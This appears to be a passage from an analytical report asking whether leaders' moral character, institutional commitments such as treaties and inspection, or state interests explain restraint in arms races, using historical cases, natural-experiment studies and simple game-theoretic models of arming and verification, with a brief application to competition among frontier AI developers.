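# Leaders' character and institutional commitments as explanations of restraint in military technology races

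## The question and the explanations on offer

An arms race is a peacetime contest in which two states, or two coalitions of states, keep adding to their armaments in response to each other. Even in an arms race, a state sometimes declines to build a weapon for which it has the scientists, factories and money, or builds it and later dismantles it. One explanation for this restraint is the moral character of the state's leaders. Another is the treaties, inspections and laws that bind them. A third is that the state has no good use for the weapon, in which case its restraint needs no further explanation.

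Which explanation is right matters for policy as well as for history. If restraint comes mainly from leaders' character, a society worried about a dangerous technology should care most about whom it puts in charge and how such people are raised and trained. If it comes mainly from institutions, the society should focus on drafting agreements, inspecting for violations and enforcing the terms. If it comes mainly from states' self-interest, neither approach will achieve much while the weapon still benefits them.

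### Arms races and the security dilemma

The definition above follows *Arms Races*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), which required the increase to be competitive and to arise from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase can be in the number of weapons or in their quality. A build-up alone is not a race. Huntington did not count the expansion of the United States navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently happened without regard to any other power. Similarly, a state that stops building when no one is competing with it has shown little restraint.

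Huntington's list of races includes the naval contest between Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912, which is also a clear example of the security dilemma. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used that term to mean that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the Germans knew that a navy of that size could also raid a coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany then built a powerful fleet, which the British took for an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the King that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British view was half correct, because the German navy was indeed an instrument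 against Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to them.

Two simple games show why good intentions may not be enough. In the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. In the arms version, each state likes mutual disarmament best, being the only one armed second best, an arms competition third, and being the only one disarmed least. Such a state will arm only if it doubts that the other will disarm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state prefers being the only one armed to mutual disarmament. If the players meet only once, arming is then the rational choice whatever the other does, so trust alone would not remove the temptation to arm.

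The rival explanations of restraint concern different parts of this game. A leader of good character might prefer mutual restraint to being the only one armed, which would make the game a Stag Hunt on that leader's side. An institution can show each side what the other is doing and warn early of a breach, which makes being cheated less dangerous. Someone who explains restraint by interest looks at how the weapon, the geography and the cost affect the value of each outcome.

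### Restraint and its grades

Restraint here means not developing, building, testing or deploying a weapon or capability that a state could have, or giving up one it already has. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Those without a bomb were exercising restraint, but a country that lacked the physicists or reactors to build one was not.

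Restraint also varies in degree. A state may decline to do the research, do it but build nothing, build but not deploy, or give up what it has built. According to Sagan, India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and by the mid-1990s had gathered material and components for a moderate-sized arsenal, but was not testing or deploying weapons. South Africa built six atomic weapons, stored them disassembled, and destroyed them in 1991. Niv Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, also asks why states freeze or downscale a programme without ending it.

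These grades differ in how much a state gives up and how easily an outsider can observe its restraint. A state that keeps its components in storage has given up little because it can assemble them later, whereas a state that never did the research would have to start from nothing. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can confirm that nobody is working on an idea. An explanation that holds at one grade may therefore fail at another. Restraint at any grade is unilateral if a state adopts it without a binding promise from a rival.

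### Character and ethical formation

Character here means a person's stable moral dispositions, such as honesty, courage or concern for people they will never meet. Ethical formation is the shaping of those dispositions by upbringing, education, religion, professional training or service. In an essay for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, Robin Phillips gives the traditional view that people acquire virtues slowly, by habit, and usually in the company of others who already have them. In the process they also acquire practical judgement, which goes beyond knowing the right answer. On this view, a student can learn ethics as a subject fairly quickly without becoming braver.

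Character is easy to confuse with belief. When American officials disagreed over a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, its opponents, according to Jervis, felt that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Russian lead, and its advocates expected catastrophe if Russia got there first. Two equally conscientious people could have stood on opposite sides of that argument. Phillips's own chief illustration has the same difficulty. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983, declined to treat a computer warning of five incoming American missiles as real, and Phillips credits his prudence and courage. Yet Petrov also believed, from his training, that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. (His decision concerned the use of weapons and not their development, so it is at most an analogy for restraint as defined here.)

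A leader's background is also distinct from character. Army service may have formed a leader's conscience, but it may equally have taught the leader what weapons can do, or introduced the leader to friends who have an interest in buying them. A finding about background is therefore evidence about character only if there is further reason to think that the experience changed the leader's dispositions. National identity, meaning a leader's view of what the country is and where it stands among others, is separate from character too, since a scrupulously honest leader may want the bomb out of a belief that a modern nation ought to have one.

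Leaders' public speeches are a poor guide to their intentions. In *What Is a Moral Foreign Policy?* (2019), the political scientist Joseph Nye observes that intentions include personal motives as well as stated values. He notes that most leaders express noble goals in public, but that ego or self-interest may corrupt those goals in private.

An individual can change events for reasons other than moral character. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, argue that political scientists have wrongly neglected individual leaders. They open with the Russian empress Elizabeth, whose death in January 1762 saved Prussia from defeat. Her successor, Peter, idolised Frederick the Great of Prussia, made peace at once and called the Russian armies home. Peter's feelings reversed the policy of a great power, but his admiration for Frederick was not a moral virtue. The character account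 needs a narrower claim than Byman and Pollack's, that leaders' moral dispositions in particular made the difference.

### Institutional commitments and norms

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, John Mearsheimer (1994) defines institutions as sets of rules that stipulate how states should cooperate and compete. States negotiate these rules, usually write them into agreements, and often create organisations with their own staff and budgets to administer them. This report uses the term somewhat more broadly because it also covers what happens inside states and companies. An institutional commitment may be a treaty, a verification regime (a standing arrangement for gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement), a domestic law, or an organisational rule, such as a company's written requirement that a safety test precede any release. All of these bind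 whoever holds the office. A president's announcement that the country will not build a weapon is not a commitment in this sense, because the next president can drop it without breaking a rule or agreement.

Institutional commitments vary in how tightly they bind. Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it invokes its supreme national interest.

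Norms fall between character and institutions. A norm is a shared expectation about how one ought to behave, and the standard example is revulsion at poison gas. An officer may refuse to order a gas attack because the idea sickens him, in which case the norm works through conscience. A government with no such scruple may refuse because other states would condemn and isolate it. The norm then works from outside, much as a treaty does, though perhaps without a text or inspectors. The two routes often operate together. Military academies and churches teach norms, so ethical formation is one way norms reach decision-makers, while treaties put norms in writing, which critics can then cite. Norms can also work against restraint. In what Sagan calls the norms model, a state's decision to acquire nuclear weapons, or to refrain, symbolizes its modernity and identity.

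### The accounts at their strongest

The character account starts from the observation that rules depend on people to write them, interpret them and obey them even when obedience is difficult. Even Mearsheimer concedes in his definition that states must choose to obey the rules they have made. New technology also produces situations that no drafter foresaw, and someone must then use their own judgement. Phillips concludes that rules, guidelines and procedures will never save us without virtue. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson go further in *Moral Enhancement*, arguing that evolution fitted human psychology to life in small groups and that humanity must now improve its moral dispositions by artificial means to avoid catastrophe. Readers can take this diagnosis seriously without accepting the remedy. Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter most when power is concentrated,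 when institutions conflict and in times of great change, and the character account is most plausible under those conditions.

Defenders of institutions can grant that leaders are selfish. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, treat states as rational egoists and still expect institutions to change what they do. A state that cannot tell what its rival is doing may assume the worst and arm against it, even when a realistic estimate of the odds would make arming a poor choice. If an institution supplies reliable information, the state can act with less fear. Institutions also make promises more credible and help each side reciprocate cooperation. Keohane and Martin expect none of this unless the states have significant interests in common. They claim that institutions make a difference even after accounting for power and interests, and that the size of the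 difference depends on both.

According to the interest account, states show restraint when a weapon is of little use, too costly or deterred, regardless of who leads them or what that leader has signed. Interviewed for the Belfer Center's *So, Do Morals Matter in U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Nye described the conventional wisdom in his field as the view that "interests bake the cake" and politicians add a little moral icing. Sagan summarises the security model as the claim that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet by other means, and otherwise willingly go without. He finds this model inadequate because weapons programmes also serve domestic bureaucracies and politicians. Farago defends it, arguing that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. Mearsheimer extends the argument to institutions, which he thinks reflect the distribution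 of power and have no independent effect on what states do. States can even use treaties to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how they negotiate stricter limits for an adversary than for themselves, as when Britain and the United States held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength between the wars.

The interest account risks becoming true by definition, because an investigator can nearly always find, after the fact, some interest that a decision served. Keohane and Martin accuse realism, Mearsheimer's school, of falling back on qualifications of this kind when a case does not fit. To test the account fairly, an investigator has to determine the state's interest from the threat it faced and the weapon's uses before looking at what the state did.

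### Where the accounts disagree

The three explanations predict different patterns of restraint among states able to build a given weapon. If leaders' character explains restraint, the states that abstain will be those whose leaders have the right dispositions, in dangerous regions as well as safe ones, and two successive leaders of the same state may well differ. If institutions explain it, the abstainers will be states under rules that are both binding and well verified, whatever their leaders' character. If interests explain it, they will be states that face no grave threat, have a powerful ally, or would gain nothing from the weapon. A match between treaty members and abstainers would not show that treaties cause restraint, because states already inclined to restraint may be the ones that sign (a selection effect).

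The accounts diverge more sharply when the leader leaves. Jervis notes that even decision makers committed to the existing order cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. If restraint rested on one person's character, it should become precarious when that person leaves, and last only if the successor has a similar character. Someone who favours the character account may reply that character is formed across whole generations of officers or scientists, so a single departure changes little. That is a fair reply, but the academy or profession that forms them is itself an organisation with rules, so the prediction becomes much like the institutional one. Under the institutional account, restraint should outlive the leader and, if it ends, end by a visible act such as a repeal or a notice of withdrawal. Under the interest account, the departure is irrelevant unless the threat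 or the cost also changes.

Under the character account, restraint should continue even without inspection, because a person of conscience keeps a promise unobserved. But a rival cannot see a leader's conscience. Mearsheimer treats it as a basic assumption that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that intentions can change quickly. Good character may therefore restrain one side while the other keeps arming. Under the institutional account, agreements between states should weaken without inspection, most of all where cheating would bring a quick advantage. Domestic laws should weaken less, since courts, auditors and colleagues can often see what foreigners cannot. Under the interest account, a state keeps abstaining from useless weapons but cheats on useful ones. Unobserved restraint therefore supports the character account only where the weapon would have been worth having.

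### Why the question now arises for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples.

Such companies compete with one another, as do their governments, so a developer willing to slow down may fear handing the lead to a less careful rival. Soon after Sam Altman returned as head of OpenAI in late 2023, Phillips described the resulting creed as a "race to conquer AI before it conquers us". He also complained that President Biden's 19,682-word executive order on AI never mentioned virtue, although he accepted that law cannot mandate it. The disagreement has since moved into politics. Axios reported in September 2026 that President Trump considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for legislation.

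The comparison with weapons is imperfect because AI companies are subject to an authority that can make and enforce law, while the states Jervis describes are not. This matters for the institutional account because a legislature can bind all the competitors within its country at once and punish those who cheat. No legislature can bind the countries that develop AI, and the security dilemma applies to them much as it did to the British and German navies.

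## How to tell what caused restraint

The character, institutional and interest accounts predict different patterns of restraint, but identifying the cause also requires knowing what would have happened without it. Robert Jervis raised this problem about leaders in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). A leader mattered if another person in the same post, facing the same situation, would have chosen differently, but nobody can observe what that other person would have done.

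The result also depends on whom the leader is compared with. Gautam Mukunda compares the actual leader with the most likely alternative, in a passage from his book quoted in LeadershipNow's *Do Leaders Really Matter?* (2012). If a country promotes only cautious people to its presidency, replacing the president with the runner-up would change nothing. On Mukunda's measure, the president therefore had no impact, even if a reckless outsider would have built the bomb. The caution these presidents share could still explain the country's restraint, although no single president's character does.

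A leader's character makes little difference in some situations. Stephen Dyson, a political scientist who draws on Jervis and Fred Greenstein, notes that leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine and nearly so in an extreme emergency, because everyone runs out of a burning room. Leaders are likely to differ in the wide range between, where several courses are reasonable. Most decisions about developing a weapon probably fall in that range, since they take years and have competent advocates on both sides. A state whose enemy has just acquired the weapon may be closer to an extreme emergency.

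Historians can still reason about what a different leader would have done. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* says that Al Gore, as president, would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. Such a conjecture is more credible if it changes one small thing, follows the consequences for a short time, and considers whether other people would have brought about the original outcome anyway. But Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, report that Jervis saw limits in even well-structured comparisons and counterfactuals. He concluded that the evidence on presidents since the Cold War does not clearly show that their individual differences explain much of American foreign policy. Those presidents all rose through the same two parties and the same electoral system, however, so his conclusion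 applies less to countries where one person can seize power.

### The case for studying individuals

Byman and Pollack defend the study of individuals against objections they trace to Kenneth Waltz, who explained international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states. Waltz argued that human nature is constant and so cannot explain why states are sometimes at war and sometimes at peace. Byman and Pollack reply that personalities vary a great deal, which could explain differences in what states do. They answer the complaint that a theory including individuals needs too many variables by arguing that accuracy matters more than simplicity. They also propose hypotheses for others to test, thirteen according to The Wilson Quarterly's *People Do Matter*. One is that states whose leaders have grandiose visions are more likely to destabilize the international system.

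The objection most relevant to restraint is that intentions don't matter, because every state must put its own security first and can never be sure what the others intend. Byman and Pollack reply that some states pursue territory or prestige even when secure, while contented states can convince rivals of their good intentions and keep defence budgets low. If they are right, a leader's aims can change how much a state arms even if the balance of power stays the same.

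Byman and Pollack argue for Hitler's influence by asking what the people around him wanted. Most Germans wished to revise the Treaty of Versailles, but few would risk another major war to do it. Senior army leaders opposed attacking France in 1940, and his generals opposed attacking Russia while Britain was still fighting. Byman and Pollack infer that without Hitler Germany would probably not have invaded Russia in 1941. They are making Mukunda's comparison, and they have evidence for it because the likely alternatives to Hitler left a record of their views. An equally good argument that a leader caused restraint would need a record showing that rivals for the leader's post pressed for the weapon.

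### Deaths in office as a natural experiment

Economists studying growth have found a partial substitute for the missing comparison. Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence because the economy can cause them, as when a recession brings down a government. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths is unrelated to the economy. They left out assassinations, which may have political causes. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 such deaths, of which 57 had usable growth data before and after and did not fall too close to another death.

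Jones and Olken model a country's growth in a given year as *g* = ν + θ*l* + ε, where ν is a constant for the country, *l* is the quality of its leader, θ is the effect of that quality on growth, and ε is random noise with variance σ². They compared average growth in the *T* = 5 years before each death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders have no effect, θ is zero and the change in growth has a variance of 2σ²/*T*, from noise alone. If leaders matter, the variance rises by 2θ²σ*ₗ*²(1 − ρ), where σ*ₗ*² is the variance of leaders' quality and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. They therefore test for unusually large changes in either direction, because growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one does. The test can miss a real effect if successors closely resemble the leaders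 they replace, as in the country that promotes only cautious people.

The changes in growth after leaders' deaths had a variance 31% greater than noise would produce. If leaders made no difference, a result this large would arise 5.7% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's tests and 1.7% of the time on another that makes fewer assumptions. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The average change across all the deaths was almost exactly zero, as expected if good and bad leaders are equally likely to die. The effect disappeared when they pretended that each death had happened five years earlier. They found a strong effect for the 29 autocrats but could not detect one for the 22 leaders of democracies. They conclude that leaders matter where institutions are too weak to constrain them.

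This is good evidence that leaders can change something as large as a national economy, but it is not evidence about character, because "quality" in the model covers anything about a leader that affects growth, including competence and economic beliefs. It also doesn't show which leaders affected growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant. Jones and Olken also looked for changes in armed conflict after leaders' deaths and found none, though they warn that conflicts may be too rare for their sample to reveal an effect.

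Jones and Olken could compare economic growth before and after leaders' deaths, but no comparable natural experiment exists for decisions to build or renounce a major weapon. A researcher would need dozens of leaders who died of natural causes or accidents while their states were able to build the weapon but had not decided whether to. Jones and Olken's list includes Nehru and Shastri in India, Nasser in Egypt, Mao in China, and Chiang Kai-shek and his son in Taiwan. But growth can be measured every year, whereas a state may face the choice about a bomb once in a generation. The threat can also change around the time the leader does. Nehru died in May 1964 and China tested its first nuclear weapon that October, so a comparison of India before and after his death would mix the effects of the two events.

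Researchers who study diplomacy have enlarged the sample by adding close elections, in which a few votes decide who governs, but the samples are still small. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) uses 26 unexpected deaths and 56 close elections in major countries. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) uses 25 deaths and 42 close elections, and the deaths predict shifts in alignment only weakly. Their F statistic, the usual measure of predictive strength, is 7.9, compared with 26.5 for elections, and economists commonly want at least 10. Only a small part of either sample could involve a state deciding about a new weapon. Treaties are even harder to study this way because states join them deliberately.

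### What compliance shows

Compliance with an arms agreement does not show that the agreement caused restraint, because states may have agreed only to limits they would have kept anyway. Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars whom their critics call the managerial school observed that states mostly comply with treaties although punishment is rare. They concluded that the way to deal with lapses is to settle disputes, give technical help and make conduct more visible. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. They imagine a school-board member who supports cutting rehearsals and finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those of a district that kept its rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras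 now play easier pieces.

States tend to choose treaties they can readily comply with. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth of cooperation* as how much it requires its members to change their behavior from what they would have done without it. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow by this standard. It froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the Americans had none under construction, and it allowed the Soviets to finish the ones they were building. The second SALT treaty left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. A government could comply fully with either agreement while carrying out much of what it had already planned.

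A model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff shows why shallow treaties might be common. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the threatened punishment must last longer. A 5% cut holds if each country would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. The deepest sustainable cut is about 37%, and it requires the threat of permanent retaliation. These figures depend on assumptions about how each side values trade and the future. The same reasoning applies to arms treaties when each side would gain by cheating, and it implies that states unable to punish one another will tend to sign treaties that require little of them.

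The history of arms control partly supports this. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was, according to Downs and colleagues, both the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most violations. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. The START agreement between Washington and Moscow fits less well. It cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%, without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system whose plans would serve as the baseline had ceased to exist, so the cuts may have been shallower than they look.

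That reply is reasonable, but it shows that depth depends on a counterfactual too. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating the counterfactual from the situation when states signed, or from the earlier trend, but admit that both estimates are crude. There is also a danger of explaining away every deep treaty that lacks enforcement by saying that the parties' interests must have changed. Their argument establishes that a high rate of compliance is not enough to show that a treaty restrained anyone, but it leaves open whether a particular treaty did.

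### The selection effect

A similar error arises when the states that join a treaty already differ from those that don't. In a hypothetical world of 1,000 states with no interest in nuclear weapons and 1,000 with some interest, 900 of the uninterested states and 300 of the interested ones join a treaty against the bomb. The treaty has no effect, so 2% of uninterested states and 20% of interested ones seek the bomb whether or not they have joined.

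| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested states | 900, of which 18 seek the bomb | 100, of which 2 seek it |
| Interested states | 300, of which 60 seek it | 700, of which 140 seek it |
| All states | 1,200, of which 78 seek it (6.5%) | 800, of which 142 seek it (17.75%) |

Suppose non-members of a treaty are nearly three times as likely as members to seek the bomb, even though the treaty has no effect. The gap arises because three-quarters of the members had no interest in the bomb to begin with, compared with one-eighth of the non-members. A researcher who knew which states were interested could compare members and non-members with the same level of interest, and would find no difference. In practice, researchers have to infer interest from signs such as a hostile neighbour or a powerful ally, and any differences in interest that those signs miss can still bias the comparison.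 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu have tried to correct for this problem when estimating the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Selection can also exaggerate a real effect. If treaty membership halved the chance of seeking the bomb in both groups, 39 of the 1,200 members (3.25%) would seek it. Non-members would then appear more than five times as likely to seek it, even though the treaty had only halved the risk. The treaty may therefore have worked even if selection occurred.

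The same example applies to leaders. If the 900 and the 300 are states that choose a cautious leader instead of states that join a treaty, and the leader's caution makes no difference, cautious leaders will still preside over fewer weapons programmes, because contented states chose most of those leaders. The same thing can happen within one country over time. Voters who have lost interest in an expensive weapon may elect someone who promises to scrap it, and biographers may later attribute the restraint to that leader's conscience.

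Controlling for treaty membership can lead researchers to underestimate how much a leader's character contributed to restraint. Suppose a conscientious leader signs a treaty because of her convictions, and the treaty then restrains her successors. Comparing leaders only among treaty members removes part of her influence from the estimate, because signing was one of the ways she exerted it. Character and institutions are not always competing explanations, so researchers have to decide whether to estimate the leader's whole effect or only what remains once the treaty is in place.

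### Measuring character

A leader's character is harder to document than a treaty, which has a text and a date. The simplest mistake is to call a leader good because he gave up a weapon and then explain the decision by his goodness. This reasoning is circular and could explain any act of restraint. Evidence of character must therefore come from the leader's other conduct before the decision, preferably conduct that involved some sacrifice.

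Hindsight can also make explanations based on character circular, though less visibly. Biographers know what a leader went on to do, so they may treat a youthful act of kindness as a sign of later renunciation while overlooking similar acts by a leader who armed. Byman and Pollack recognise this problem in their own list of aggressive, vainglorious rulers who went to war, acknowledging that other leaders may have had the same traits but stayed at peace and so never become known for them. Similarly, some leaders who built terrible weapons may have had scruples that are now overlooked.

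Speeches have the advantage of coming before the outcome. *Personality and International Politics* (Kaarbo 2018) discusses research on world leaders' personalities, including Leadership Trait Analysis, a method that uses leaders' words to score them on traits such as need for power and distrust of others. The same scoring rules apply to every leader, which limits analysts' freedom to find what they expect. But speechwriters draft many of the words. The traits are also not moral virtues, since a distrustful leader may be honest.

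Researchers can measure experience more reliably than character. They can look up whether a leader once fought as a rebel, an experience that Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz link to the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but not how the fighting affected that leader's conscience.

Poor measurement can also bias results against the character account. If half the variation in a set of character ratings is random error, a simple regression will show only about half of the true effect. Records of treaty membership contain almost no error. In a study that includes both, the treaty may look more important simply because researchers measured it more accurately.

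### Tests for a good study

A useful study starts with states that had the ability and some reason to build the weapon, including those that built it. Byman and Pollack deliberately chose cases in which the individual's influence was obvious. That was sensible for generating hypotheses, but a test needs cases that could have contradicted the theory. Studying only leaders who renounced weapons cannot show whether those who built them were less conscientious.

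The researcher should then record the threat, the leader's character and the terms of any treaty as they stood before the decision. Ideally, the people who rate character would not know what the leader decided about the weapon, although this is hard to arrange with famous leaders. To judge what would have happened under a different leader or without the treaty, the researcher also needs to find out who else might have held the post and what they wanted, or what production plans existed before negotiations began.

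Timing is another check. If a leader or a treaty caused the restraint, the restraint should begin after the leader takes office or the treaty takes effect, while the threat stays roughly constant. Repeating the test with a false date should reveal no such change. Following the same leader as the rules change, or the same rules as leaders change, is especially informative. *Mayoral Experience or Municipal Capacity?* (2026), a study of municipal budgets in Peru, found that the COVID-19 pandemic had practically no effect on the value of mayors' experience within a single term, when the same mayors were in office throughout. A conventional analysis could suggest that the pandemic made experience more valuable, but a turnover of mayors in 2019 accounted for most of that apparent change.

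The Peruvian study also warns against treating agreement among several statistical methods as independent confirmation. Methods that use the same data can agree because they share the same omission. If a researcher has not measured how much a state wanted the bomb, repeating the comparison with other methods will not supply that information. New evidence might, such as cabinet minutes in which ministers say what they would have done if the treaty had failed or the leader had lost office.

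## Formal models of racing, moral cost and inspection

In the historical record, leaders, rules and threats tend to change together. A formal model separates them by assumption, so a researcher can strengthen a leader's scruples or improve inspection while holding everything else fixed. The model can show the conditions under which an explanation of restraint would hold, but it can't show whether those conditions ever existed.

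The game below is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two states decide at the same time whether to arm or restrain. The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −2 |
| Arm | 4 | 1 |

A leader who cares only about these payoffs will arm. If the rival restrains, arming brings 4 instead of 3, and if the rival arms, it brings 1 instead of −2. The rival reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises only because having the weapon alone is worth more than mutual restraint. If arming alone brought 2.5 instead of 4, two amoral leaders could both restrain as long as each expected the other to, and the interest account could explain their restraint without conscience or treaties.

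### Conscience as a cost of arming

One way to model a leader's character is to subtract a moral cost, *m*, from the leader's payoff for arming. The payoff is then 4 − *m* if only the leader arms and 1 − *m* if the rival arms too.

If the moral cost *m* is below 1, the leader still does better by arming whatever the rival does, so the moral cost doesn't change her choice. If *m* is above 3, she restrains even when she is certain that the rival will arm, because arming would bring her 1 − *m*, which is less than −2. An amoral rival can then arm and get 4 while her country gets −2. If *m* is between 1 and 3, her choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint brings her 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and arming brings (4 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when *p* ≥ (3 − *m*)/2. A leader with *m* = 2 therefore restrains only if she thinks the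 rival is at least as likely to restrain as to arm.

Two such leaders are playing a Stag Hunt, so mutual suspicion can still lead both to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how easily that can happen when leaders cannot see each other's motives. In their model, the costs and benefits of arming may be moral or psychological and vary from leader to leader, and each leader knows only her own. In the illustration, suppose values of *m* are spread evenly from 0.8 to 2.8. One leader in ten has *m* below 1 and always arms. Nobody can then be more than 90% confident of a rival's restraint, so leaders with *m* up to 1.2 arm too, bringing the total to two in ten. Confidence falls to 80%, leaders with *m* up to 1.4 arm, and so on until everyone does, including people with strong scruples. The spiral continues only if each drop in confidence leads more leaders to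 arm. If one in ten had no scruples and the other nine all had *m* = 2, those nine could be 90% confident of a rival's restraint. They need only 50%, so all nine could refrain from arming.

Non-binding talks can sometimes stop the spiral. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which the most aggressive and the most peaceable leaders both send a conciliatory message, because both mainly want the rival not to arm. Leaders in the middle care more about matching the rival, so they send a hostile message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but ends the uncertainty about what it will do. If leaders who arm regardless of what the rival does are rare enough, the chance of a race falls almost to zero. But a conciliatory message does not distinguish a peaceable leader from an aggressive one. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval accord that limited his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention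 of respecting the treaties he signed.

### Inspection in the same game

Now suppose the two states agree to restraint and admit each other's inspectors. The inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, in which case the rival arms before the cheater gains an advantage, and both get 1. Otherwise the cheater gets 4. Cheating therefore yields 4 − 3*d* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Any *d* above 1/3 deters even a leader with no scruples, so the agreement holds even if inspectors miss nearly two-thirds of cheating.

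Conscience and inspection also reinforce each other. With *d* = 1/3 on both sides, a leader with *m* = 2 needs only 25% confidence in her rival instead of 50%, because each may learn of the other's arming in time to respond. A scruple of *m* = 0.5 is too weak to matter without inspection, but with inspection it halves the detection rate needed to deter her, from 1/3 to 1/6. Her rival can accept the lower rate only if he knows about her scruple. Otherwise, he will still insist on 1/3.

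Inspectors may also see secrets unrelated to the forbidden weapon. Suppose this exposure lowers each state's payoff by *kd*. The agreement is then worth 3 − *kd*, which beats racing only if *d* is at most 2/*k*. With *k* = 4, the states can tolerate any *d* up to 1/2, and since they need at least 1/3, a deal is possible. With *k* = 8, they can tolerate only 1/4, so no level of inspection meets both limits, and they will race although both would prefer mutual restraint. If both leaders had a scruple of 0.5 and each knew this about the other, they could still reach a deal at *k* = 8, with *d* anywhere from 1/6 to 5/16.

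### Coe and Vaynman's model

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the transparency-security trade-off, the conflict between strong inspection and safe inspection, the main obstacle to arms control. Arming is expensive, so two states should both gain by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would produce and keeping the money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for their failure to do so, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete. A state can prove that it is complying by letting the other inspect it, so they ask why states so often refuse.

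In their model, state A bargains with state B over disputed issues, period after period. A either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or counter-arming. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to spend *c* on an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. An agreement that relies only on A's own intelligence-gathering can hold if

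δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *c*

Here δ is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to this one, *S* is the gain from having an agreement, *W* is what B could expect once armed, and *V* is what B could expect if caught. The left side is the reward B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The agreement is easier to sustain when detection is better, and harder when B can build the weapon quickly or when the weapon would greatly increase B's power.

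If A's intelligence is not good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But what they learn may help A in a war or an arms race, and A may gain more by exploiting it than by keeping the agreement. B may therefore refuse inspectors even when it has no forbidden weapon to hide. In the illustration the harm from openness is fixed, whereas here it comes from what A might do with the information. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

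How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and the state. Inspectors need access to a few large plants to verify a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear bomb. They could need access to many military bases to verify a ban on turning that material into bombs, because the work is quick and resembles ordinary explosives testing. A state with a free press and civilian-owned factories also has fewer secrets that inspections could expose.

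In principle, a leader's character could solve the problem. B could safely admit the inspectors if A's leader would never misuse what they found, but B would have to know that she wouldn't. An institutional alternative is a neutral inspectorate that reports only on compliance, though this works only if B trusts it.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

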